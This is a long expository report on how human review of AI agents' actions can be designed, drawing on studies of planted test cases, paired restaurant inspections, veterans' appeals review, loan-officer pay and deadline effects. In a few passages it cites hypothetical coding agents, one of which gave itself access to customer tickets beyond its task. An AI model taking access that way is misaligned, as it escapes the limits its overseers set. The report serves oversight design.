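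Staff should know that planted cases exist, roughly how common they are, who sees the results and whether the results affect pay, but not when a planted case is coming. Anthropic told its testers less, which is reasonable in a single study but would soon damage trust among permanent colleagues. Reviewers should see the right answer soon after they decide. No one should face discipline for a single miss, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of bad cases has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five.

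Approving a planted case must not cause real harm, and rejecting it shouldn't waste other people's time. Anthropic avoided harm by changing only what the testers saw. A review team also has to intercept escalations of planted cases, so that a data owner doesn't investigate something an agent never did.

Over time, reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Suppose they recognise half of the planted bad cases and reject all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest. Their measured catch rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, while their catch rate in live work is still 60%. Knowing about the tests can also make live work less safe. If there are four planted cases for every real one, a reviewer who sees something alarming has good reason to think it is a test and may not treat it as urgent. Reviewers should handle every case as real until the organiser says otherwise.

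The team can make planted cases harder to recognize by replacing them after a few uses and varying who writes them. It should also compare the results with random audits of live approvals. If reviewers catch more planted cases over time but the audits still find as many false approvals as before, the reviewers have probably learned to spot the tests.

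## Field trials of paired review and random quality checks

Planted errors show how often reviewers miss a problem, but not whether a second reviewer improves everyday decisions. Two large field studies tested this. In one, restaurant inspectors in and around Seattle worked in pairs one day a week and became stricter and apparently more consistent. In the other, lawyers checked a random share of decisions on veterans' benefits for nearly 15 years, and the decisions they checked did no better in court than the rest.

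### Paired inspections in King County

Health inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, normally visit restaurants alone and record violations of the food code on a standard form. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each inspector in this group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, scored each restaurant separately and then discussed their differences. The other half worked as before.

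*Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017), a talk by the manager of the county's food programme, gives some of the ground rules. Pairs visited only full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' own areas. That probably made it easier to disagree, because neither inspector was commenting on the other's past work.

The pairs disagreed in about 60% of inspections, although they were looking at the same conditions. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, specify that these were differences over major items in the food code. If one difference is enough to count as a disagreement, the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the form has 25 major items and a pair disagrees on each with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disagreement is

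1 − (1 − d)²⁵

which reaches 60% when d is only 3.6%. The pair would then agree on more than 96% of the individual items. The 25 items are an assumption, but an AI review team that gives one verdict per case shouldn't use 60% as a benchmark.

It is also unclear what the inspectors disagreed about. In a 2016 magazine article, Ho writes that they differed both in how they judged the size of the risks and in how they applied the code. Ho and Elias later wrote that the inspectors agreed on the risks but differed in what they cited. The county's account, Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), also describes general agreement on risk and many subtle differences in documentation. A safety team could tell which kind of disagreement its own reviewers have from the probabilities of harm they state in a calibration review.

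The two inspectors scored independently, but they stood in the same kitchen. One of them, Ray Solis, had been in the job for 18 years and routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, since a slicer can look spotless and still be dirty inside. A colleague standing next to him would have seen the dirt too, and the two might have agreed on a violation that the colleague would never have found alone. Three inspectors said they had learned from Solis, so joint visits seem to be a good way to teach people where to look. But joint visits probably understate how much inspectors differ when they work alone. In the invented case of the coding agent, Ines missed the identity documents because she never opened the folder, and nobody would have found that out if she had reviewed the case at Ruth's desk.

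### What the weekly meetings added

The county used the disagreements to choose topics for weekly meetings called huddles. Inspectors judged photographs from the field, worked through difficult parts of the code in teams and discussed how much discretion they had.

Elias describes an exercise on a rule that lets restaurants keep some perishable food at unsafe temperatures for up to four hours if they meet five conditions, including written procedures, a correct starting temperature and a marked discard time. The inspectors settled which conditions left them any discretion. In one scenario, chicken sits in a hot case at 120°F with no written procedures, no known starting temperature and no discard time. That is a violation, and the inspector has no discretion. In another, a kitchen labels its cooked meat correctly and says it throws away leftovers, but can't find its written procedures. If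 this is the first time, the inspector may pass the kitchen, provided the report says the procedures must be in place by the next inspection and someone checks then.

The second answer is a good model for an AI review team because it lets inspectors approve despite a known shortcoming only if they record it and set a date for fixing it.

### More violations and less variation

Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that staff in the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, which brought them closer to their colleagues.

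The number of inspections makes the result look more precise than it is. Ho randomized inspectors, and one inspector's visits resemble each other because a lenient person is lenient in every restaurant. If each inspector makes m visits and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between inspectors, N visits carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. With 40 inspectors making 700 visits each and a ρ of 0.1, the 28,000 visits would be worth about 395. (The 40 and the 0.1 are invented.) Comparing inspectors with their own earlier records, as Elias's charts do for both groups, recovers much of the lost precision because it removes stable differences in strictness.

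The evidence for greater consistency is probably weaker than the evidence for more citations. Measuring consistency requires estimating how much inspectors differ from one another, which takes many inspectors, no matter how many restaurants each one visits. With 20 inspectors in a group, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 24% below the estimate to 46% above it. Ho's summary says that peer review caused the rise in cited violations but only that it "appeared to" reduce variability. Public Health Insider, however, treats consistency as the main result.

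The finding about reluctant inspectors also needs care. An inspector who cited very few violations before the trial may just have been visiting unusually clean restaurants, and would then tend to cite more afterwards with or without peer review. The fair comparison is with inspectors in the control group who cited equally few violations before the trial.

### Were the decisions more correct?

More citations and more consistency don't prove that inspectors made more correct decisions. Suppose three inspectors visit the same restaurants and assign the following average violation points.

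| Inspector | Before peer review | After peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 8 |
| Middle | 10 | 11 |
| Strict | 13 | 13 |
| Average | 9 | 10.7 |

The average rises by about 19%, and the gap between the most lenient and the strictest inspectors shrinks from nine points to five, much as in King County. Peer review made the lenient inspector far more accurate if the restaurants deserved 13 points, but if they deserved 4, it led the only accurate inspector to abandon the right score.

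Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, a review of ways to improve officials' decisions, credit the trial with increasing accuracy as well as consistency. That is plausible because violations are usually physical facts, such as a dirty slicer, that one inspector can point out to another. But the number of violations cited is not enough to establish that accuracy improved. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds the same limitation in experiments on journal and grant review, which establish changes in reviewers' behaviour more clearly than improvements in their judgment.

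Some of the extra citations may also have been for problems that inspectors already noticed but handled by talking to staff. The owner of a fast-food chain complained to Ho that many inspectors had either not been thorough or had only coached his staff verbally. If peer review got those inspectors to write the problems down, it made the county's records more complete, though restaurants may have become no safer in the short run. In an AI review team, the same change would reduce how often reviewers accept a risk without recording it.

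Citations also differ from a safety team's approvals because a restaurant usually stays open after a citation. The decision closest to a rejection is closing the restaurant, which happens in only about 1% of inspections, and the trial's main results are about citations. Encouragingly for high-risk cases, Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021) found in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* that King County's inspectors cited critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, much more reliably than minor ones. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study showed the opposite pattern, disagreeing more about suicide than about attention-deficit disorder. A likely reason is that many critical violations depend on something an inspector can measure, such as the temperature of a chicken. Safety teams may get better agreement on serious risks if they can state them as concretely.

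### What it cost, and what came after

The inspectors mostly liked peer review, although many had expected it to cause tension and one described an earlier attempt at standardization as "torture". One wrote that it was nice not to feel so alone, and another learned that a person he had seen around for years was also a food inspector. Ho and Elias designed and ran the trial, so they may have selected favourable comments, but the county made peer review permanent for all inspectors, monthly or every two months.

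The permanent version takes fairly little extra time. According to Elias, staff development went from 145 to 189 hours a year per inspector, or from 7% to 9% of working time. Time for standardization and quality assurance doubled from 48 to 96 hours, but shorter staff meetings offset part of the increase. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day would get through about 1,100 cases in the extra 44 hours a year.

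Inspectors still differed substantially after peer review, so the county designed its restaurant ratings to reduce the effect of those differences. It averages up to four inspections and ranks each restaurant against others in the same ZIP code, where the same inspector has usually done most of the inspections. A safety team could similarly adjust its statistics for strict and lenient reviewers, but that wouldn't help with an individual approval, which takes effect as soon as one reviewer gives it.

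Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made the county's inspectors less strict. The county introduced the ratings in stages from January 2017 so that researchers could measure the results, and hired outside inspectors to observe kitchens without reporting to the restaurants. After 18 months, Ho and Elias found no appreciable change in foodborne illness, hospital admissions or risky practices, yet the county's own inspectors were citing fewer critical violations. Nobody was paying them to be lenient, but a citation could now lower a rating posted at the restaurant's door, and that seems to have been enough. Reviewers of AI systems could come under similar pressure if each rejection counted against a product team on a dashboard visible to the whole company.

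### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs denies a claim for benefits, the veteran can appeal to a judge at the Board of Veterans' Appeals and, if that fails, to a federal court. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied the Board's attempt to catch errors before cases reached federal court.

For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the opinion before the Board issued it. The goals were to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court reversed.

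Because drafts were selected for review at random, the reviewed drafts should have differed from the others only in being reviewed. Ho and colleagues could therefore compare the two groups' later outcomes, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by the same four authors, also reports that reviewed cases fared no better than the rest.

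Too little data is an unlikely explanation for this result. Suppose the court sends back 80 of every 1,000 decisions, and the attorneys flag 60 of every 1,000 drafts. If the judges correct all 60, but those drafts were no more likely than others to be sent back, the number sent back falls only to about 75. If all 60 were among the 80 that the court would have sent back, it falls to 20. About 45,000 of the 600,000 drafts would have gone through review, which gives a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points on a rate of 8%, so even a fall from 8% to 7.5% would probably have shown up. At these invented rates, either the attorneys' objections were almost unrelated to the court's, or the judges often left the errors in.

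### An accuracy figure that discouraged corrections

Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the review probably failed by design, because meeting the target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. The Board's accuracy rate is the share of reviewed decisions without an error, as the Board defines errors, so every memo gives a judge the chance to fix an opinion but also lowers the rate. If the attorneys flag 60 drafts in 1,000, the rate is 94%. If they also flag 30 more with weak explanations that a court might well reject, more veterans get a sound decision, but the rate drops to 91%. A manager who has to report the rate to Congress has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of error.

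According to Ames and colleagues, the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other outside bodies with an appearance of accuracy. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), notes that the Board reported 94% accuracy in 2018, the same year its output rose by 62%. Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019) reports that David Ames, who used to run the review office, told Stanford its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". His inside knowledge makes the account more credible, though one of the four authors, evidently Ames, had also designed an alternative programme that their article draws on for its proposals.

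The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the Board's checks again a few years later. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that the Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and that nobody checked the calculation. The Board had lost data, and GAO couldn't verify the rate for two of the four years it examined. Over three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. The Board had not fully analysed why the court sent decisions back.

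The Board's 94% and the court's 80% could both be correct, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and presumably pick those with the best prospects. If 60 of 1,000 decisions were flawed, and veterans appealed 75, including all 60, the court could send back 80% of the appeals while 94% of all decisions were sound. This would require nearly every flawed decision to reach the court, which seems unlikely.

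The Board has since changed some of this. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure for what it now calls a quality assurance rate, with a second office to certify the figures. Judges have ten days to say whether they will make the correction in each error memo. The Board reports the share who agree as a compliance rate, and officials told GAO that it has been high. The Board now has information it lacked before, but a judge can agree to a correction without improving the opinion. An AI safety team that tracks corrections should check whether someone actually withdrew the permission or changed the code.

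The Board rejected GAO's recommendation to study whether its judges decide consistently. It said judges must be independent, the facts of each case differ, and forcing consistency would be inappropriate. GAO answered that it wanted the Board to look for shared misunderstandings of the law, not to dictate verdicts. The Board's objection is partly persuasive for judges but much less so for AI reviewers, who apply their employer's policy and have no authority to depart from it.

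### What the Veterans' Appeals study could not detect

Comparing reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones shows whether a review improved the draft that received it, but can't detect a benefit that reached every draft. If judges wrote more carefully because any opinion might be selected, both groups would improve equally and the comparison would show no difference. It would also miss anything a judge learned from a memo and applied to later cases. Detecting these effects would require a comparison with judges who were never subject to review.

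Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, because a veteran who wrongly wins has no reason to appeal. The court would therefore almost never see wrongful grants, which are the closest parallel to a false approval. For a safety team, the study is good evidence that a random check can fail to correct the decisions it covers, but it provides little evidence about whether the check would have caught approvals that should have been refusals.

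### Radiology's dispute over scores

Radiologists have argued for years about whether colleagues should score each other. In RADPEER, a programme that the American College of Radiology set up in 2002, a radiologist who opens an older scan for comparison also scores a colleague's original report on it. The best score means agreement, and lower scores depend on how understandable the mistake was. The scores can go into statistics on individual radiologists.

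The reviewer usually has the colleague's report at hand, so this is countersigning rather than independent review. Critics within radiology also objected that reviewers gave nearly every report the best score, that they disagreed about how to score the same mistake, and that people took a bad score as an accusation. Any one of these problems would make the totals hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers in two departments notice half of all errors. The first department makes errors in 4% of its reports, and its reviewers record a fifth of the errors they notice. The second makes errors in 1% of its reports, and its reviewers record four fifths of those they notice. Both departments will report an error rate of 0.4%, although the first department's actual rate is four times as high.

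Many departments have since replaced the scores with peer learning. Radiologists submit instructive cases, including misses and good catches, and discuss them as a group without scoring anyone, usually with the original radiologist's name removed. The evidence for peer learning is mostly that departments collected more cases for discussion and that staff preferred the new system. This suggests people became more open about mistakes, which is valuable, but it is weak evidence that they missed fewer tumours, because submissions would rise whether radiologists were making more mistakes or just admitting more of them.

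Experiments in other jobs give the critics of scores some support. Ho and Sherman's review finds that telling people how they rank against their colleagues doesn't seem to work well. In one randomized trial, it lowered exam scores among trainee health workers, and in another, sales improved after a company stopped doing it. However, some less rigorous studies of private firms found that rankings raised productivity. Ho also describes an experiment in Oakland around 1970 that let police officers with complaints against them discuss their cases with senior officers instead of facing formal disciplinary review. Aggressive incidents appeared to fall among those who took part, but the participants had volunteered, and budget cuts ended the programme before anyone could tell whether the change would last.

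The strongest argument for keeping scores is that a team can't estimate its miss rate from cases that people choose to submit. A team can avoid most of the dispute by scoring only random and planted cases and holding separate, unscored discussions. King County came close to this by recording every disagreement between inspectors and using the results to choose training topics.

### Comparing the programmes

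| Programme | Who reviews | Independent judgments | Discussion | Main use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County | A random colleague | Separate scores, same visit | In pairs and weekly meetings | Training and clearer guidance |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals | Staff attorneys | No, they read the judge's draft | A memo to the judge | A published accuracy rate |
| RADPEER | Another radiologist | Usually not | Optional | Statistics on radiologists |
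| Peer learning | A group of colleagues | Usually not | Yes | Learning, without scores |

The studies in this table can't establish that independent judgment and discussion work while memos and scores don't. King County's programme and the Board's differed in every column, and in the work itself, so any of the differences could explain the results. Even within King County, the inspectors in the trial got paired visits, weekly meetings and new guidance together. The trial shows that the whole package changed how they inspected, but it can't show whether the meetings would have done as much without the visits. That matters because a weekly meeting costs much less than sending two people to do one person's job.

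It is also unclear whether colleagues make better reviewers than outsiders. Ho and Sherman call the King County study the only randomized trial of peer review in a government agency. Their wider search found generally favourable results for peer coaching among doctors and trainee teachers, but external or professional coaches did better than peers in life-coaching experiments with MBA students and with adults in general.

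The two field studies also measured success differently. King County's trial counted what inspectors recorded, while the Board's programme was judged by whether it changed court decisions. The programme might have looked productive if researchers had instead counted the errors that the Board's attorneys flagged. King County's trial might have shown no effect if it had needed to show a fall in illness, since inspectors can become stricter long before anyone can detect such a change.

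## What pay, targets and deadlines did to approval decisions

Banks are a good place to study how pay affects approvals, because they eventually find out which approved loans went bad. AI-safety reviewers seldom earn a bonus for each approval, but many have a queue to clear or a launch date to meet. Patent examiners, drug regulators and disability judges have worked under similar pressure, although their mistaken approvals are harder to identify.

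### Loan officers paid for each approval

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011; published in The Journal of Finance in 2015) compared pay schemes in an experiment with about 200 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers, who had a median of ten years' experience, judged real past applications for small-business loans. The lender already knew how these loans had turned out, so the researchers could pay for results without waiting. Each session contained four loans in good standing, one that had defaulted and one application that the lender had refused. The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each officer for each session.

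| Pay scheme | Pay for approving a good loan (rupees) | Pay for approving a loan that defaults | Pay for declining | Break-even risk of default | Applications approved | Defaulting loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| Performance | 50 | −100 | 0 | 33% | 69% | 61% |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | None | 84% | 81% |

Under performance pay, approving a loan with default probability p earns an officer 50(1 − p) − 100p on average, so the officer breaks even when p is one third. Under volume pay, an officer who cares only about money should approve every application. The officers didn't, which Cole and colleagues attribute partly to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. But officers on volume pay still approved 81% of the loans that defaulted and 71% of the applications that the lender had refused. Under baseline pay, they approved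 49% of the refused applications.

Overall accuracy was 64% or 65% under every scheme. Volume pay led officers to approve more good loans and more bad ones. The two effects on accuracy cancelled out, so a bank that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

The same averages give a rough d′, which measures how well someone tells good cases from bad. It was about 0.2 under both baseline and volume pay, and 0.4 under performance pay. Volume pay therefore mostly changed the officers' threshold, while performance pay seems to have made them slightly better at judging loans, perhaps because they read more of each file. All these values are far below reviewer B's 2.7 in the 1,000-output example, because defaults are hard to predict from a loan file. The improvement is uncertain. Performance pay cut approvals of defaulting loans by 11 percentage points in one analysis, but by a statistically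 insignificant six points in another that accounted for which officer judged which loan.

Officers also rated each applicant's credit risk, knowing that the rating would not affect their pay. Under volume pay, their ratings were about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable, but the difference shrinks to 0.006 when Cole and colleagues account for which officer rated which loan. This is not much evidence that volume pay skews ratings, but it is a reason to watch for the problem in AI review. If reviewers under pressure to approve also rated risks more favourably, their records would make their approvals look safe.

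The experiment's effects may differ in size from those in AI review, because a third of the applications were bad, far more than in most safety queues, and no bank lent money based on the officers' decisions. The direction of the effects would probably be the same, because the officers were experienced professionals and the sums involved were only about one and a half times their usual hourly wage.

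### What a three-month delay did

A real bank can't pay for loan performance on the day of approval, because loans take time to go bad. Cole and colleagues therefore postponed the bonus by three months in some sessions. To measure effort, they gave officers an allowance and charged them for parts of the loan file, letting them keep whatever they didn't spend.

Officers bought clearly more information than under the baseline scheme when performance pay was immediate, but no more when the same pay came three months later. Ordinary impatience is a poor explanation, since even at 20% annual interest a three-month wait reduces the value of a payment by less than 5%. Some officers may have needed the money sooner or doubted that they would get it.

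Delaying bonuses may weaken bad incentives too. When officers were paid by volume, the loans they approved were about $110 more profitable if the bonus came later, though the evidence for this difference is borderline. Cole and colleagues also tried giving officers 200 rupees at the start of a session and taking money back for bad approvals, a version of the clawbacks some people propose for bankers. This had no clear effect on effort or profit.

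### A bank that paid for volume and speed

In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (working paper 2014, journal article 2018), Agarwal and Ben-David studied a pay change at one of the largest US commercial banks. In January 2005, the bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer decided. The bank hoped that officers would seek out new customers.

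The number and quality of applications hardly changed, but the officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. They approved 59% of applications, compared with 51% for colleagues who stayed on salary that year. In 17% of cases they approved more money than the customer had requested, which their colleagues almost never did. They also decided about three days faster, in a process that normally took 40 days.

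Within a year, 5.2% of their loans had defaulted, versus 4.2% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months, Agarwal and Ben-David estimated the increase at 1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3%.

That average understates how risky the extra approvals were. For every 100 loans that officers would have made on salary, with 4.3 defaults, they made 131 on the bonus scheme, with 7.2 defaults (5.5% of 131). If the first 100 loans were as safe as before, the other 31 produced 2.9 defaults, a rate of about 9%. This figure is rough, because some of the extra defaults probably came from lending too much to customers whom the bank would have accepted anyway. But it shows why a team that starts approving more should look at the cases it would previously have stopped, rather than at its average.

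The extra loans looked sound in the bank's files. Approved customers had credit scores as good as before, and the bank charged them similar interest rates. Officers gave outside credit scores nearly twice as much weight as before and much less to their own risk rating, which drew on interviews with the customer. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers ignored bad signs that never reached the file, though nobody can observe this directly. A hurried human reviewer could make the same mistake by approving a coding agent's change that passes all its tests but requests access with no obvious need for it.

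To protect loan quality, the bank took away officers' bonuses if a later review found that more than 5% of their approvals were unsatisfactory. Defaults still rose, and a review that relied on the loan file would have had trouble spotting problems the file didn't show.

The bank assigned officers to the two groups by which of its two personnel computer systems held their records, not by lottery. This weakens the comparison, although the groups looked alike the year before. The bank also changed the officers' job and pay at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of rewarding volume, rewarding speed and telling officers to act as salespeople.

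The bank's risk department tracked defaults every month. At the start of 2006 it recommended ending the scheme, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary. The bank could correct the mistake within about a year because bad loans default quickly and it knew who had approved each one.

### Less time for each patent application

Time pressure can favour approval even when nobody is paid to approve. Under US law, an inventor is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a legal reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding one has to grant the patent.

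US patent examiners have about 19 hours per application on average, and the patent office expects them to work faster after each promotion. At the top of the usual scale, an examiner has roughly half as long as a beginner for the same kind of application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more patents as their time shrank. The additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality.

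Promotion also changes other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work. The study covers a series of promotions, so one such change is less likely to explain the whole pattern, but it isn't a randomized trial of working time. No complete list of invalid patents exists either, because few patents reach a court.

Suppose a safety reviewer finds hidden problems at a steady rate per minute and approves the case if none turns up. If the miss rate is m with the full time, it is √m with half the time. Under this simple model, halving reviewer B's time would raise the miss rate from 20% to about 45%. The real increase could be smaller if reviewers drop their least useful checks first. A team can avoid some of these misses by making escalation the default when time runs out.

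### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return commits to acting on most applications by a deadline. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered in the weeks before these deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and were also more likely to receive a serious safety warning after approval.

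The 95% confidence interval for that 5.5 was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because very few drugs are withdrawn. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how researchers classify each drug. Suppose companies withdraw 5 of 60 drugs approved near a deadline and 4 of 240 others, for an odds ratio of 5.4. If two of those five drugs belong in the other group, the ratio drops to about 2.

FDA officials disputed the data and the finding in the same journal later that year. Carpenter and colleagues defended their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

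Even with perfect data, the cause would be uncertain. Difficult applications take longer to review, so risky drugs might be approved near the deadline even if the deadline made no one less careful. Comparing them with drugs approved soon after a missed deadline helps, because those drugs were presumably at least as difficult to review. Overall, the evidence that approvals bunch near deadlines is stronger than the evidence that deadlines cause harm.

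The study gives AI review teams a good reason to compare approvals made just before a launch date with other approvals, but not to assume that the last-minute ones are five times as dangerous. The FDA can meet its deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. A safety team's deadline should work the same way, so that a rejection or an escalation also counts as on time.

### Judges whose approvals nobody appealed

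People denied disability benefits by the US Social Security Administration can ask for a hearing before one of its judges. Usually nobody at the hearing argues against the claim. As at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, so appeals rarely reveal mistaken approvals.

In 2007, the agency asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, decided 1,284 in the 2010 fiscal year and approved all but four, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation. That is about an hour and a half per case in a 2,000-hour working year, compared with three to four hours for a judge who meets the target. Approving is quicker than refusing, since a judge can approve a strong claim from the documents without a hearing.

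In 2017 Daugherty pleaded guilty to offences involving more than $609,000 in payments from Eric Conn, a lawyer whose clients' claims he had approved. The payments explain why he favoured those clients, but not why he could continue for years. A 2013 report by staff of the Senate's homeland security committee described employees' repeated complaints about him and managers who valued his output because it helped the office meet its goals. He was an excellent judge on the agency's main measures because he made many decisions and hardly any were appealed, but an honest judge who approved claims without reading them would have had the same record.

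Other judges seem to have done something similar without taking bribes. In 2014, the agency's inspector general looked at 44 judges with unusually high output and approval rates, and estimated that they had improperly approved about 25,000 cases over seven years, at a cost of about $2 billion. In a report that year, the Republican majority's staff on the House oversight committee blamed the agency for putting volume ahead of quality. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a judge is wrong, and some claimants whose approvals lacked proper support were probably still disabled. The inspector general's estimate is stronger evidence than the approval rates because it came from reviewing actual cases.

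The agency later limited how many cases a judge could receive in a year and began checking a random sample of approved claims before paying them. For a safety team, the sample matters more than the limit because the team, like the agency, can't rely on complaints to reveal mistaken approvals.

### A mandate to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

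By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
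| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because volume grew so much, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 11 such changes then and 99 in the later period. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The multitask result would predict this, because reviewers were also developers with their own output to increase, and the company's target gave them no credit for reading a colleague's code.

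The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to a revert.

Stable revert rates are weak evidence that review stayed sound. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate is therefore roughly

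share of changes with a defect × chance that someone notices × chance that they revert

If 4% of changes have a defect, people notice half of those, and developers revert half of the ones noticed, the revert rate is 1%. If the share with a defect doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%. Overloading reviewers could plausibly both let more defects through and make people less likely to notice them.

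Growth also lowers the apparent revert rate, because reverts of changes from an earlier, smaller month are compared with the current month's larger total. Volume grew 3.1-fold over about 13 months, or roughly 9% a month, so if a typical revert comes three months after the original change, the rate looks about 22% lower than it would at constant volume. Developers may also repair defects instead of reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but they can't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. They found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

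Reverts are even less informative about safety. In the hypothetical case of the coding agent that gave itself access to customer tickets, the change fixed the tests and worked as intended, so developers would have had no reason to revert it.

The study shows how a company can meet a productivity target while human review declines, without its usual quality figures showing a problem. It can't show that the target itself made reviewers lenient. Output barely changed when the officer announced the goal, and rose as individual developers used AI more.

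The evidence from AI developers' public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people cause much of it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the AI tools appeared, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

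### Paying for outcomes that arrive late

Rewarding reviewers for how their approvals turn out suits lending unusually well, because defaults appear quickly and a bank can match each one to an approval. Cole and colleagues report that over 90% of defaults on the loans they studied came within the first five months. But if an AI-safety reviewer lets an agent copy confidential data, the harm may appear two years later, or without anyone connecting it to the agent.

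The strength of a delayed reward depends on h, the share of false approvals the team has traced by the time it pays, and w, the weight a reviewer gives to a payment that far away. The penalty that influences today's decision is the nominal penalty multiplied by h × w. Waiting longer raises h but lowers w, as in these invented figures.

| Bonus paid after | False approvals traced (h) | Weight on a payment that far away (w) | Share of the penalty that counts |
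|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 1 year | 5% | 0.6 | 3.0% |
| 3 years | 10% | 0.2 | 2.0% |

One year is the best of these choices, but only 3% of the penalty has any effect. If a bank traced 90% of its defaults within five months, and its officers valued a payment five months away at 80% of an immediate one, 72% of the penalty would have an effect.

Paying reviewers by outcome can also penalize good decisions. If a team's threshold is a 5% chance of harm and a reviewer approves 100 cases that each have a 3% chance, about three will cause harm even though every approval followed the policy. The reviewer would learn to apply a stricter threshold than the team chose, at least for the kinds of harm that people trace.

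Scoring reviewers on randomly sampled, adjudicated cases avoids the delay and most of the luck involved in scoring them on outcomes. But the senior reviewers who adjudicate may be wrong, and late outcomes help show when they are. When harm surfaces, the team can check what the reviewer could have known at the time and whether the senior reviewers would have approved the same case. If they would have, the team has to change its standard, and penalising the reviewer who applied it would achieve nothing.

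## Precedent and disagreement in moderation, safety labelling and exam marking

When a team settles a disagreement or changes its standard, reviewers who weren't at the meeting need to know the result. They can look it up in a precedent file, which is a searchable record of decided cases. The file can save the team from having the same argument twice, but a mistake in it can be repeated in many later decisions.

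### What an entry holds

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete 40,000 files from a company's test storage because nobody has opened them for 90 days. The reviewers disagree, a senior reviewer approves the deletion, and the team writes an entry.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | 40,000 files in test storage, unopened for 90 days, with no customer data. A nightly backup covers them. |
| Decision | Approve |
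| Reasons | The team can restore the files within an hour |
| Dissent | Ruth would escalate until someone has tested a restore |
| Scope | Deletions from test storage that the nightly backup covers |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the backup changes |

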